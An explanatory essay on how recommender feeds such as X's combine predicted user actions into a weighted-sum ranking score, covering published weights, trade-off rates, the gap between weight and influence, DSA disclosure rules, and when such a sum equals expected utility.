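# Ranking by a weighted sum of predicted outcomes: what the weights mean, how well the sum approximates user utility, and where it fails

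## How several predictions become one ranking score

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items to show a person from a collection too large to look through. Feeds, video sites, shops and news aggregators all depend on one. Early systems used ratings. GroupLens, a mid-1990s system for the Usenet discussion forums, let users score each post with one keystroke, and Netflix began with star ratings. *Beyond Engagement*, by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, recounts that it was hard to get people to rate everything, so designers turned to things people were already doing, such as clicking a headline or buying a product.

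Users can respond to a post in many ways, so a platform has to combine its predictions of those responses into one score before it can rank posts. Most large platforms do this in roughly the same way. They predict how likely the user is to take each action, multiply each prediction by a weight that sets how much the action counts, and sort posts by the sum. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, describes this as the core of ranking on most social platforms and believes the same holds for YouTube, Netflix and Amazon.

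### From a request to a sorted list

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so it is the easiest case to follow step by step.

When a user opens the feed, the system gathers candidates, the items it will consider for that request. X (2026) draws them mainly from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from posts by other accounts that a search model matches to the user's history. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August 2026 code, the system starts with a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. It keeps 15 extra because a final visibility check removes some posts.

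The system makes its predictions after it gathers items and before it sorts them. An *outcome* is something a user may do or experience with an item, such as a click, a share, minutes watched or an answer to a survey. A *predicted outcome* is a model's estimate, for one user and one item, of that outcome's probability or expected amount. X uses a single neural network, Phoenix, to predict all the outcomes at once. In May 2026 X listed fifteen, including likes, replies and reposts as well as negative responses such as "not interested", mute, block and report. Facebook's set is similar. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists how long a user will spend looking at a post, and its *Facebook Video AI system* adds the chance that the user will hide or report a video.

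The predicted outcomes can include survey answers as well as behaviour. Facebook has asked some of its users whether particular posts were worth their time, and YouTube has asked people how satisfied they were with its recommendations. As Partnership on AI explains, a platform can train a model on those answers, predict how other users would answer, and include that prediction in the score alongside predicted clicks and likes.

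The like term in X's formula is the probability that this viewer will like the post, not the number of likes it already has.

Next comes the formula itself. Write o1, o2, ..., on for the predicted outcomes. Each gets a *weight*, the number by which the system multiplies it, and the score is the *weighted sum*:

score = w1·o1 + w2·o2 + ... + wn·on

The platform gives positive weights to outcomes it wants more of and negative weights to those it wants to avoid. Mathematicians call this weighted sum linear scalarisation, because it turns a list of numbers into a single number (a scalar) by multiplying each one by a constant and adding the results.

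X makes several adjustments after computing the sum, and these can change the final order. It scales down repeated posts by the same author. According to Mintlify's third-party documentation of the code, the multiplier is (1 − floor) × decay^k + floor, where k is the number of that author's posts already ranked higher. With the August settings, a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25, an author's top post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5% and the one after that 43.75%. Posts by accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. If a post's negative terms outweigh its positive ones, the code compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, so such posts rank below all the others but keep their order among themselves. X may also move one little-seen post by a small account up to around the fifteenth or sixteenth slot, and a further step spaces out similar posts.

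These corrections have to come afterwards because Phoenix scores each candidate against the user's history without reference to the other candidates. The weighted sum therefore contains no information about the list as a whole. A post's score also stays the same whatever else is in the batch, which lets X store the scores and reuse them if the user refreshes within three minutes.

Some rules remove a term from the sum for certain posts. The weight on watching a video applies only to clips longer than ten seconds. A newer rule applies to posts that fish for replies. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the code X released in early December 2026, Mick reports that X labels such posts and that, according to X, a labelled post gets no credit for its predicted replies. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick can only infer that the rule is active.

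### Three posts and three weights

This example uses invented numbers to rank three candidate posts for one user by three predicted outcomes: click, share and report. A click has weight 1, a share has weight 10 and a report has weight −100.

| Post | P(click) | P(share) | P(report) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lurid headline | 0.40 | 0.010 | 0.0030 | 0.40 + 0.10 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
| Repair guide | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.0005 | 0.10 + 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.35 |
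| Friend's photo | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.20 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.24 |

The guide comes first, the photo second and the headline last. If the weight on a report changes from −100 to −20, the headline's score becomes 0.40 + 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.44. The guide rises only to 0.39 and the photo to about 0.25, because their report penalties were already small. The headline moves from last place to first, although the user, the posts and all the predictions are the same.

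If r is the size of the report penalty, the headline scores 0.50 − 0.003r and the guide scores 0.40 − 0.0005r, so the headline ranks above the guide when r is below 40. It ranks above the photo when r is below about 86, so between those two values it is second. A small change to a weight often leaves a given list unchanged, but it swaps two posts if it moves the weight past the value where their scores are equal.

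All of this assumes that a predicted report probability of 0.003 means three reports in a thousand showings. A model has good *calibration* when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, users share about 2% of the posts to which it gives a 2% chance of a share. Calibration matters much more in a weighted sum than in a ranking by one outcome, where doubling every probability would leave the order unchanged. If the report weight is −20 but the model overstates every report probability fivefold, the scores are the same as with accurate probabilities and a weight of −100, which nobody chose, and the headline drops back to last place. Errors that vary from post to post are worse, because no single adjustment to the weight can correct them.

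### Formulas that platforms have published or leaked

In 2023 Twitter became the first major social media platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. The formula had the form just described. Its weights, which are no longer current, were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with, −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report, according to Twitter documentation reproduced by the software vendor PostEverywhere.

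X's May 2026 release again gave the formula, Σ (weight × P(action)), but not the values of the weights, which X published in August. The table compares the August values, as Foreground Digital (2026) transcribed them in *X published the real rules of reach*, with those Mick found in early December.

| Outcome | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
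| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

A mutual follow is an account that the user follows and that follows the user. In August, an ordinary reply and a quote each had a weight of 5, a repost had a weight of 1, and each second spent looking at a post had a weight of 0.004. A visit to the author's profile had a weight of zero, so X predicted it but didn't use the prediction in the score. Reports are rare, so the large negative weight of −234 normally multiplies a very small probability.

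X keeps adjusting its weights, so any table of them goes out of date within weeks. The weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October and −53.07 in early November before reaching its December value.

The word "weights" can be confusing here because engineers also use it for the millions of numbers a neural network learns in training. X has published the weights of its scoring formula. It has also released a small trained version of Phoenix, but *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the repository, lists the live model's learned numbers among the things X withheld. An outsider can therefore calculate a score from a given set of predictions but can't reproduce the live model's predictions.

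For other platforms the public record is thinner and older. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, quote a formula from leaked TikTok documents:

P(like)·w_like + P(comment)·w_comment + E[playtime]·w_playtime + P(play)·w_play

Here E[playtime] is the average time the model predicts the user will spend on the video, and the other three terms are probabilities. The quoted formula omits the values of the weights, but one ratio from Facebook's past is well known. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each of them, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Giving the angry face that much weight turned out badly and became a standard cautionary example.

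Companies use elaborate models to predict outcomes but combine the predictions with simple arithmetic, which makes the ranking easy to adjust. In X's code, the weights are constants in a configuration file, so a team that wants shares to count for more can edit one number without changing the model. Milli and colleagues similarly say the formula is popular because it gives designers a control they can understand. Employees typically set the weights by hand, using experiments on live users, survey results and their own judgement.

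### What the score might stand for

A high score means that the user will probably take actions the platform has chosen to weight positively and probably won't take those it weights negatively. The reason to rank by this score depends on what it is meant to represent. It could represent at least three things, and people who discuss ranking switch between them without saying so.

*User utility* is how good it is for the user to be shown the item, judged on reflection. Milli and colleagues define an item's true value in nearly the same way and contrast it with an immediate, automatic preference. Nobody observes user utility directly, and a click is sometimes poor evidence of it.

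Another is *retention*, whether people keep coming back over months and years, which companies track with counts such as daily active users. Cunningham argues that platform leaders care most about retention and would give up a substantial amount of engagement (clicks, replies and other single actions) to get more of it. Engagement and retention usually rise and fall together. In experiments that compare engagement-ranked feeds with chronological ones, he reports, the ranked feeds have 1% to 9% more daily active users in the long run and increase time spent by 10% to 99%. But when YouTube switched in 2012 from maximising clicks to maximising watch time, clicks fell at first and retention later rose.

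The platform also has its own aims besides keeping users. The company wants to keep advertisers calm, avoid trouble with regulators and app stores, and sometimes, out of a sense of duty, avoid spreading harmful material.

Engagement, user utility and the company's aims can differ, as they do for clickbait and sensitive content. Clickbait gets a lot of engagement but disappoints people, and retention has mostly risen when platforms have demoted it, so users and the company both want less of it. What Cunningham calls sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse or hyper-partisan politics, is also engaging, but demoting it often lowers retention. When platforms have surveyed their users about it, the answers have been mixed and often more favourable than the company expected. Platforms demote it anyway. Including such a demotion in a ranking score serves the company's aims but loses some retention.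 Its effect on user utility is an open question, because people may or may not endorse on reflection what they enjoy in the moment.

Engagement seems to show what people want when they can see all of an item before reacting, as with a joke or a photograph. It is much weaker evidence for a news story, because readers can't see whether the story is true when they click. Some engineers nonetheless deny that there is any gap between what people engage with and what they want, and think a company that second-guesses its users is being paternalistic. Cunningham compares ranking news stories by engagement to selling apples by their looks alone, which would fill the shops with handsome apples that taste of nothing. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led study which found that X's ranking counts outrage as interest and fills the feed accordingly.

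A company can measure retention with a long enough experiment, and it can state its own aims. It can't measure or state a user's utility in the same way, but utility is what a feed's users have most reason to care about, and it is the main concern from here on. The weighted sum contains only predictions of what people do or report, each multiplied by a constant. In what sense could such a sum stand in for a user's utility?

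## What the weights tell a reader and what they hide

People choose the weights in that sum, so the weights are a natural place to look for a platform's view of what users value. A weight sets a rate of exchange between outcomes. How much an outcome affects the order of a feed also depends on the predictions, which a table of weights doesn't include, so it is usually wrong to read the weights as a ranking of outcomes by importance.

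### Why engineers like the formula

The formula splits ranking into predicting each kind of feedback and combining the predictions into a score. *xMTF* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a separate module for each step. The prediction module has correct answers to learn from, because the platform soon finds out whether the user clicked. The module that combines the predictions has no such answers, because users rarely say how satisfied they were with an item overall. Engineers can check predictions of sharing against the logs, but they have to judge how much a share is worth when they set its weight.

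A weighted sum also lets the company change how much an outcome counts by editing its weight, without retraining any model. If a single model produced the final score directly, the company would have to redefine what the model learns and train it again.

Each score also splits into parts that a person can read. In the earlier example with three posts, the lurid headline finished 0.04 behind the friend's photo. It gained 0.20 on clicks and 0.05 on shares but lost 0.29 on reports, so predicted reports put it last. The formula doesn't show why the model predicted so many reports, which is much harder to explain.

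Milli and colleagues call the weights a "more interpretable design lever" than methods that learn an item's value automatically. They add that a person choosing weights might account for creators changing what they post in response to the ranking, which the automated methods generally can't do.

Finally, a weighted sum has few numbers to tune compared with a neural network. Even so, trying five values for each of fourteen weights would mean testing about six billion combinations, and every serious test needs live users. Milli and colleagues note that a full search is typically too expensive.

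Cao and colleagues found that a fixed weighted sum performed worse than more flexible ways of combining predictions in a simulator built from KuaiRand, a public dataset of Kuaishou users' behaviour. Sessions averaged 898 seconds of watch time when every user had the same weights. The best method that kept the weighted sum but adjusted its weights for each user and request reached 1,153 seconds. Their own system, which replaces the fixed formula with a learned curve for each prediction, reached 1,280 seconds. In a week-long live test, it raised daily watch time by 0.83% over a system that used a weighted sum with adjustable weights, which they describe as one of their largest gains of the year.

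Most of the improvement in the simulator came from letting the weights vary between users, which already makes the ranking somewhat harder to interpret because no single table of weights describes it. The experiment also measured success by watch time, which is a poor guide to user utility for the reasons given earlier. It shows that a fixed weighted sum produces less watch time than other methods can, but it is much weaker evidence that users would be better off without a fixed sum.

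### A weight is a rate of exchange

If one predicted outcome, o1, falls by one unit, the score falls by its weight, w1. To restore the score, another outcome with a positive weight, o2, has to rise by w1/w2. This ratio is the *trade-off rate*, the amount of o2 that makes up for losing one unit of o1.

X's December weights were 20 for copying a post's link and 0.708 for a like. If a post's chance of a copied link drops by one percentage point, its score falls by 0.2, and its chance of a like must rise by about 28 percentage points to compensate. This rate is the same whether the user will almost certainly like the post or probably ignore it, and whatever the other predictions are. Using a weighted sum means assuming fixed rates like this one, which is a strong claim about anyone's preferences.

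Only the ratios between weights affect the order, so a weight has no meaning on its own. Multiplying every weight by ten multiplies every score by ten and doesn't change the order. A designer can therefore fix the size of one weight and express the rest relative to it, so a formula with k outcomes has k − 1 free numbers. A formula with the fifteen outcomes X listed in May has fourteen free numbers.

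This makes it easy to misread a change. X's weight on a report was −234 in both August and December, but over those months X raised the weight on a like from 0.5 to 0.708 and cut the weight on a click from 0.4 to 0.274. As a result, the number of likes needed to offset one report fell from 468 to about 331, while the number of clicks needed rose from 585 to about 854.

(The rule about ratios applies to the sum itself, and later steps can break it. In the version of X's code that Mintlify documents, the system adds a fixed constant to positive scores and then discounts some of them by a percentage. The overall size of the weights can then matter too, because the constant doesn't grow with them.)

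A weight also depends on the unit used to measure the outcome. In August, X gave each second spent looking at a post a weight of 0.004. If X had measured the time in minutes, the weight would have been 0.24 and every feed would have stayed the same. A reader therefore can't tell whether X cares more about time or likes by comparing 0.004 with the 0.5 for a like. The reader has to compare a like with a specific amount of time, and at those weights 125 seconds counted as much as one like.

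### Weight times spread

A term that adds the same amount to every candidate can't change their order, however large its weight. An outcome affects a ranking only to the extent that its predictions differ between candidates. The usual measure of this is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, and "spread" means that here. As a first approximation:

influence of an outcome ≈ size of its weight × spread of its predictions among the candidates

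An outcome with weight 1 whose predictions have a spread of 0.1 typically moves scores by about 0.1. Another with weight 20 and a spread of 0.002 moves them by about 0.04. The first has two and a half times the influence of the second, despite having a twentieth of the weight. If the two vary independently, the first accounts for 86% of the variance in the scores, because variance depends on the squares of those movements.

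The three posts from the earlier example show the same thing. Their weights differed by a factor of a hundred:

| Outcome | Weight | Spread among the three posts | Size of weight × spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 1 | 0.125 | 0.12 |
| Share | 10 | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| Report | −100 | 0.0013 | 0.13 |

By this measure, the three outcomes had almost equal influence. The large weight on reports mostly just offset their rarity.

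Real outcomes differ in frequency by even more than this. *xMTF* reports in its appendix that users in KuaiRand clicked on 37.93% of the videos they were shown, liked 1.51% and shared 0.09%. These average rates limit what the spreads can be but don't determine them. The table below shows how large a weight each outcome would need to match the influence of a click with weight 1, under two assumptions. In the first, each outcome's spread is proportional to its rate. In the second, the model predicts every outcome perfectly, so each prediction is 0 or 1 and the spread is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the rate.

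| Outcome | Rate in KuaiRand | Weight needed, spread proportional to rate | Weight needed, perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 37.93% | 1 | 1 |
| Long view | 26.35% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Like | 1.51% | 25 | 4.0 |
| Comment | 0.25% | 152 | 9.7 |
| Follow | 0.12% | 316 | 14 |
| Share | 0.09% | 421 | 16 |

No real model predicts perfectly, so the last column is an extreme case. Even there, a share needs sixteen times the weight of a click to have equal influence. Under the first assumption, if a designer gave shares a weight of 20 and clicks a weight of 1, intending to favour shares heavily, clicks would still have about twenty times as much influence as shares.

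The weight of 20 may still be correct. If one share is worth twenty clicks to the user, 20 is the right weight, and shares should have little effect on the order when the model can't predict which posts will get them. But readers can't conclude from the weight alone that the feed mainly rewards shares.

### Evidence from league tables

Statisticians studied this confusion in composite indicators before anyone published a feed's weights. A composite indicator is a single score built from several measurements. The Human Development Index, for example, ranks countries by combining life expectancy, education and income. Most composite indicators are weighted averages, so the arithmetic is the same as in a feed. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, examined six of them and found that the stated weights hardly ever matched the measurements' actual influence on the score.

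Suppose a dean scores faculty members by an equal average of publications, teaching and administrative work. If publications have a variance of 7, the other two have a variance of 1, and the three are uncorrelated, the squared correlation with the score is 0.778 for publications and 0.111 for each of the others, a ratio of 7 to 1 despite the equal weights. The dean can fix that by rescaling the measurements to have equal variances. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, their squared correlations with the rescaled score are 0.657 each, against 0.227 for publications, and a researcher could fairly complain that the university now values teaching nearly three times as much as publishing.

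To measure influence in real indices, Paruolo and colleagues ask how much the variance of the final score would fall, on average, if one measurement were the same for everybody:

Sᵢ = Var(E[score | xᵢ]) / Var(score)

Here E[score | xᵢ] is the average score among countries or universities with a given value of measurement xᵢ. When that average is a linear function of xᵢ, Sᵢ equals the squared correlation used in the dean example. If the measurements are uncorrelated, this squared correlation is the measurement's squared weight times its variance, divided by the sum of those products over all measurements. The 86% above comes from this calculation.

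They found large gaps between weight and influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a weight of 1/9 and income a weight of 1/3, yet fixing enrolment would have removed 81% of the variance in the index and fixing income 84%. The researchers called the weights "little more than cosmetic" because all four measurements rose and fell together so closely. In the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had 20% of the weight but only 9% of the measured influence. The Sustainable Society Index gave two of its components equal weights, but fixing one would have removed about two-thirds of the variance and fixing the other less than a tenth.

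Changing the weights often can't give each measurement its intended influence unless some weights are negative. Paruolo and colleagues show that, in the linear case, exactly one set of weights adding up to 1 produces the intended influence. For four of the five weighted averages they tested, that set included negative weights. Such weights would be hard to defend, because a negative weight on literacy, for example, would lower a country's score as its literacy rose.

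In *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) examine why a measurement's influence on a score can differ from its weight. They split that influence into a part that comes from the measurement's correlation with the others and a part that is its own. To find the second part, they remove whatever the other measurements can predict and measure how much the score depends on what remains. The Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly countries manage oil, gas and mining, gives reporting practices twice the weight of each of its other three components. But reporting had 30% of the influence and one of the others had 28%, because the correlated part dominated in all four. The weights that would produce the intended influence were 0.12, 1.30, −0.46 and 0.05.

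When Becker and colleagues allowed only positive weights, the best solution put almost all the weight on reporting and none on the other three components. Their measure still gave each of those three between 19% and 26% of the influence, because it tracks how closely the final ranking follows a component, even one that plays no part in the sum. For example, X gave profile visits a weight of zero in August, but posts that attract profile visits may still have ranked high if they also attracted follows. Weight times spread measures only the outcome's own term, so it misses everything that moves along with that outcome. A reader who wants to know which posts end up at the top needs Becker and colleagues' measure, but predicting what would happen if X changed a weight requires something closer to weight times spread.

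Correlation can even reverse the apparent effect of a weight. In the three-post example clicks have a positive weight, yet the final order runs from the post with the lowest click probability to the one with the highest. The headline attracts both clicks and reports, and the reports more than cancel the clicks. A similar thing happened in the Good Country Index, which averages seven components equally. Its peace and security component had under 2% of the influence because countries that did well on it tended to do badly on the rest. (Whether a positive weight means that the outcome is good for the user is a separate matter, and it need not.)

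The specific figures for countries and universities don't apply to feeds, because a feed ranks a new set of candidates for every request, while an index ranks one fixed set. But index builders usually put their measurements on a common scale first, often from 0 to 1, which removes the crudest differences in spread. Feeds that weight raw probabilities skip that step, which is a reason to expect a wider gap between weight and influence in a feed.

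### How an unchanged weight changes its effect

An index is stable for a year, but in a feed, the spread of each prediction and the correlations between predictions can shift while the weights stay the same.

A better model can increase a weight's effect on the ranking even if the weight stays the same. A share model that has learned only the average rate gives every video a 0.09% chance of a share. It is perfectly calibrated, but the weight on shares has no effect on the ranking because every video gets the same prediction. A better model, also calibrated, gives some videos 0.01% and others 1%, so the same weight now moves videos up and down the list. A team that tests the new model on live users is therefore testing both more accurate predictions and a larger role for shares. If the feed improves, the test alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

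In a simplified model by Milli and colleagues, the best weight on a behaviour for the user is proportional to how well that behaviour separates more valuable items from less valuable ones, divided by the variance of its prediction error. Halving the error variance for shares would double the best weight on shares relative to the others. A weight that was right for the old model would then be too low for the new one, even though the new model has already made shares more influential. This result assumes that errors are independent across behaviours, but it still gives a reason to revisit the weights after a model update, even when nobody's view of what a share is worth has changed.

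The effect of a calibration error depends on its form. Overstating every probability of an outcome by the same factor is equivalent to raising that outcome's weight, as the report example showed, but adding one percentage point to every candidate's probability doesn't change the order. Errors that affect only some candidates can create a preference that doesn't appear in the weights. For example, a model that overstates likes on videos but predicts them accurately on text will push videos up the feed. Random errors also increase the spread of an outcome's predictions, which can give that outcome more influence on the ranking without adding information about what the user will do.

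Adding an outcome can also change the balance among the terms. Suppose the click and long-view terms each have a spread of 0.1 in the score. Their total has a spread of 0.14 if they vary independently, but 0.19 if their correlation is 0.8, because a video that gains on one usually gains on the other. A platform that adds long views to a formula already containing clicks may think it is adding a separate consideration when it is largely counting the same one twice.

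The same weight also influences the ranking more for some users than for others. A weight on watching video has no effect for someone whose candidates are all text posts. If someone likes nearly everything, their predicted likes may barely vary and so barely affect the order, but predicted likes could decide the order for a pickier user. These differences also affect totals over many users and requests, and YouTube has measured trade-offs that were unstable under fixed weights.

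### What publishing the weights discloses

Article 27 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms to describe the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. The description must include the criteria "most significant in determining the information suggested" and the reasons for their relative importance (text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). According to the law firm Freshfields' guide, *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, platforms don't have to describe every parameter. Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that the duty covers online platforms in general, not just the largest, and that its usefulness would depend on how it was interpreted.

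"Relative importance" could mean the size of an outcome's weight or the outcome's influence on the order of posts. "Most significant in determining the information suggested" sounds much more like influence. On that reading, even an honest list of outcomes ordered by size of weight would be the wrong answer. X's list would start with reports, which contribute very little for most posts because they are so rare.

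*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group that the Knight-Georgetown Institute convened, reviewed what platforms had published under Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The platforms listed the signals they used, but few indicated which counted most. Only TikTok and Snap gave any information about how they weighted signals, and they disclosed that engagement signals received the most weight. No platform gave the relative weights of its predictions.

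Moehring and colleagues recommend that a platform with a linear formula multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its signal before reporting it. They point out that a platform could otherwise switch from minutes to seconds and cut the published weight on time spent to a sixtieth without changing the ranking. This weight-times-spread correction removes the problem of units and makes it harder for a platform to disguise what it rewards. A system that learns its own scoring function, such as Kuaishou's, may have no table of weights to publish. The platform would instead disclose how it built the labels or the reward that the model trains on.

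The proposal doesn't specify which items the standard deviation should cover, and the choice can make a large difference. Suppose half of a platform's users have a 3% chance of liking any post and the other half have a 0.1% chance. The standard deviation of predicted likes is about 1.5 percentage points across the platform but zero within any one person's feed. A platform-wide figure would therefore show substantial influence even though likes don't affect any ranking. Calculating the standard deviation within each request and averaging the results would avoid this. A table of correlations between predicted outcomes would also help, because weight times standard deviation doesn't show whether two outcomes nearly duplicate each other or cancel out.

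The other difficulty is how much detail to disclose. Moehring and colleagues would have companies publish the quartile each weight falls in, along with the distribution of the weights, because companies may regard exact weights as trade secrets and raw weights are hard to interpret. Quartiles can hide large differences. Ranked by raw size, X's December weights on reporting (−234) and muting (−58.8) would both be in the top quarter of the ten listed earlier, although the first is about four times the second.

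X has gone further by publishing the weights themselves. An outsider can use them to calculate every trade-off rate exactly, but can't calculate the influence of any outcome without the live model's predictions for real candidates. Publishing the average spread of each prediction within a request would provide much of the missing information without releasing the model or anyone's data.

Raw weights are more useful to people who post. Under X's December weights, a creator who raises the chance of a copied link by one percentage point gains 0.2 points of score, while one who raises the chance of a like by the same amount gains 0.007. In the model by Milli and colleagues, competing creators put effort into each behaviour in proportion to its weight divided by how hard the behaviour is to manipulate. Spread doesn't affect how they divide their effort. Keeping the weights secret gives little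 protection. After Facebook changed its formula in 2018, publishers worked out what it rewarded by watching which posts did well, and BuzzFeed's chief executive warned Facebook that the new ranking was helping divisive posts reach more people and encouraging people to make more of them.

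## When a weighted sum equals expected utility

The best argument for the weighted sum is that the standard theory of choice under uncertainty leads to a sum without assuming fixed trade-off rates. This argument works for some lists of outcomes, but not for every list a platform might predict.

### The argument, premise by premise

When a feed shows someone a post, nobody knows yet what that person will do, so showing the post is a kind of gamble. Decision theorists call a gamble with known probabilities a lottery. The standard way to value a lottery is by its *expected utility*: multiply the utility of each possible result by its probability, then add. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, write it as

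U = p1·u(x1) + p2·u(x2) + ... + pn·u(xn)

where the x's are the possible results and the p's are their probabilities. This looks just like a ranking formula, with the utilities as the weights. The full argument goes like this:

1. Showing a user an item is a lottery over what happens next.
2. The user's utility depends only on which of the listed outcomes occur.
3. The better of two lotteries is the one with the higher expected utility.
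4. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities.
5. The system predicts probabilities, and its predictions are well calibrated.
6. So the right score is a sum of the predicted probabilities, each multiplied by a constant.

The premise about the better lottery follows from axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s, as Keeney and Sicherman (1975) note in *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives*. Shoppers don't always follow the theory, and *E-commerce Recommendation with Weighted Expected Utility* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2020) describes a recommender that allows for people's tendency to overrate small probabilities. But that recommender models what people choose to buy, which can reflect mistakes about the odds that aren't part of user utility.

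The argument goes wrong between the fourth premise and the fifth. The expected-utility formula uses the probabilities of complete results, exactly one of which will occur, but a feed predicts separate outcomes, several of which can occur together.

Star ratings don't have this problem because they are mutually exclusive, whereas the same person can both like and share an item. In the model by Xu and colleagues, a purchase leads to one rating on a five-point scale. Before they adjust for people's biases, the score is the sum of each rating's probability times its utility. This equals the expected utility, whatever the shopper thinks each rating is worth.

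### Likes, shares and both

Suppose a post is worth 1 to some user if they only like it and 2 if they share it, whether or not they also like it. The user has a 20% chance of liking and a 10% chance of sharing each of two posts, a flood warning and a joke. With a weight of 1 for likes and 2 for shares, both posts score 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.40.

People often share a flood warning without liking it, but suppose this user would share the joke only if they also liked it. The complete results then have different probabilities:

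| What the user does | Utility | Flood warning | Joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Like only | 1 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Share only | 2 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| **Expected utility** | | **0.38** | **0.30** |

The weighted sum is too high for both posts because it counts a like and a share together as 3 instead of 2. The error is five times as large for the joke as for the warning. This error can also put posts in the wrong order. A third post with a 35% chance of a like and no chance of a share scores 0.35, which is also its true value. It belongs between the warning and the joke, but the weighted sum ranks it below both.

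The warning and the joke get the same score whatever the weights are, because the two posts have the same pair of predictions. A neural network that received only those two numbers would also score them equally. The formula lacks the *joint probability* that the user will do both.

The missing piece appears when the utility table becomes an equation. Let L be 1 if the user likes the post and 0 otherwise, and let S be the same for a share. Then

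u = L + 2S − L·S

The last term is an *interaction*, a correction that applies only when both outcomes occur. Taking the average over what the user might do gives

expected utility = P(L) + 2·P(S) − P(L and S)

Any table of utilities over yes-or-no outcomes has an expansion like this. Set the utility of nothing happening to zero. The coefficient of a single outcome is then its utility when it occurs alone. The coefficient of a pair is whatever the two single terms fail to explain:

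m(A,B) = u(A,B) − u(A) − u(B)

A triple's coefficient is its value in the table minus its three single terms and three pair terms. Larger sets follow the same pattern, with the terms for all their smaller subsets subtracted, up to the full set. Mathematicians call these coefficients the Möbius transform of the table. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016) give the general formula in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* and note that the solution is unique.

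The full expansion for n outcomes has 2^n − 1 coefficients. For ten outcomes, that is 1,023: ten single terms, 45 pairs and 968 larger combinations. A weighted sum has only the ten single terms. For the fifteen outcomes X listed in May, the full expansion would have 32,767 coefficients.

The sum over separate probabilities is exact for every possible joint distribution only if all the interactions are zero. If a post is certain to produce a particular combination of outcomes, its score is the sum of those outcomes' weights, so the score is exact only if the combination's utility equals that sum. This must hold for every combination, so every interaction term must be zero.

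The interaction between two rare outcomes can be small if they are independent, but much larger if they tend to occur together. Users in the KuaiRand dataset liked 1.51% of videos and shared 0.09%. If likes and shares were independent, users would rarely do both, and with the utilities above, the interaction would be less than 1% of the size of the share term. If everyone who shared a video also liked it, the interaction would be half the size of the share term.

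A weight can also account for an interaction between outcomes if they overlap in the same way for every post. If 80% of the people who share any given post also like it, then P(L and S) = 0.8·P(S), and a weight of 1.2 on shares makes the sum exact. That weight differs from the value of a share on its own, and it makes the sum inaccurate for posts like the flood warning, where the overlap is much smaller.

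### A test using coin tosses

A user's utilities can't be observed directly, but a researcher can in principle test whether they are additive by asking the user to choose between gambles. Fishburn (1970) proved this in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*. Suppose someone's preferences follow expected utility and every combination of outcomes is possible. Then their utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each outcome, if and only if they are indifferent between any two 50–50 gambles in which each outcome, considered separately, has the same probability in both.

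For likes and shares, the test compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads means the user both likes and shares the post, and tails means they do neither. In the second, heads means they only like it, and tails means they only share it. Both give a 50% chance of a like and a 50% chance of a share. With the utilities above, the first toss is worth 1 and the second is worth 1.5. The user isn't indifferent between them, so no weighted sum can represent their utility exactly.

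Fishburn doubted that people would always meet the condition. He compared two gambles over two years of income. The first gives either two low years or two high years, and the second gives one of each in random order. Each year has the same odds in both gambles, but he suspected that many people would prefer the second. He thought indifference might be more reasonable when the outcomes being combined were different in kind. Likes, shares and comments are all favourable responses to the same post, so a formula that adds them may be harder to justify.

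The condition also appears in Keeney and Raiffa's textbook, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1993), under the name additive independence. In Shoham's version (*Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks*, 2013), preferences between lotteries must depend only on the separate probability distributions, not on the joint one.

Interactions can be positive too. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) gives an example in which health and wealth together are worth 5, health alone 2, wealth alone 1 and neither 0. If all four states are equally likely, the expected utility is 2. If the person is equally likely to have both or neither, it is 2.5, although the separate chances of health and wealth are still 50%. Shoham points out that lowering the 5 to a 3 makes the utility additive.

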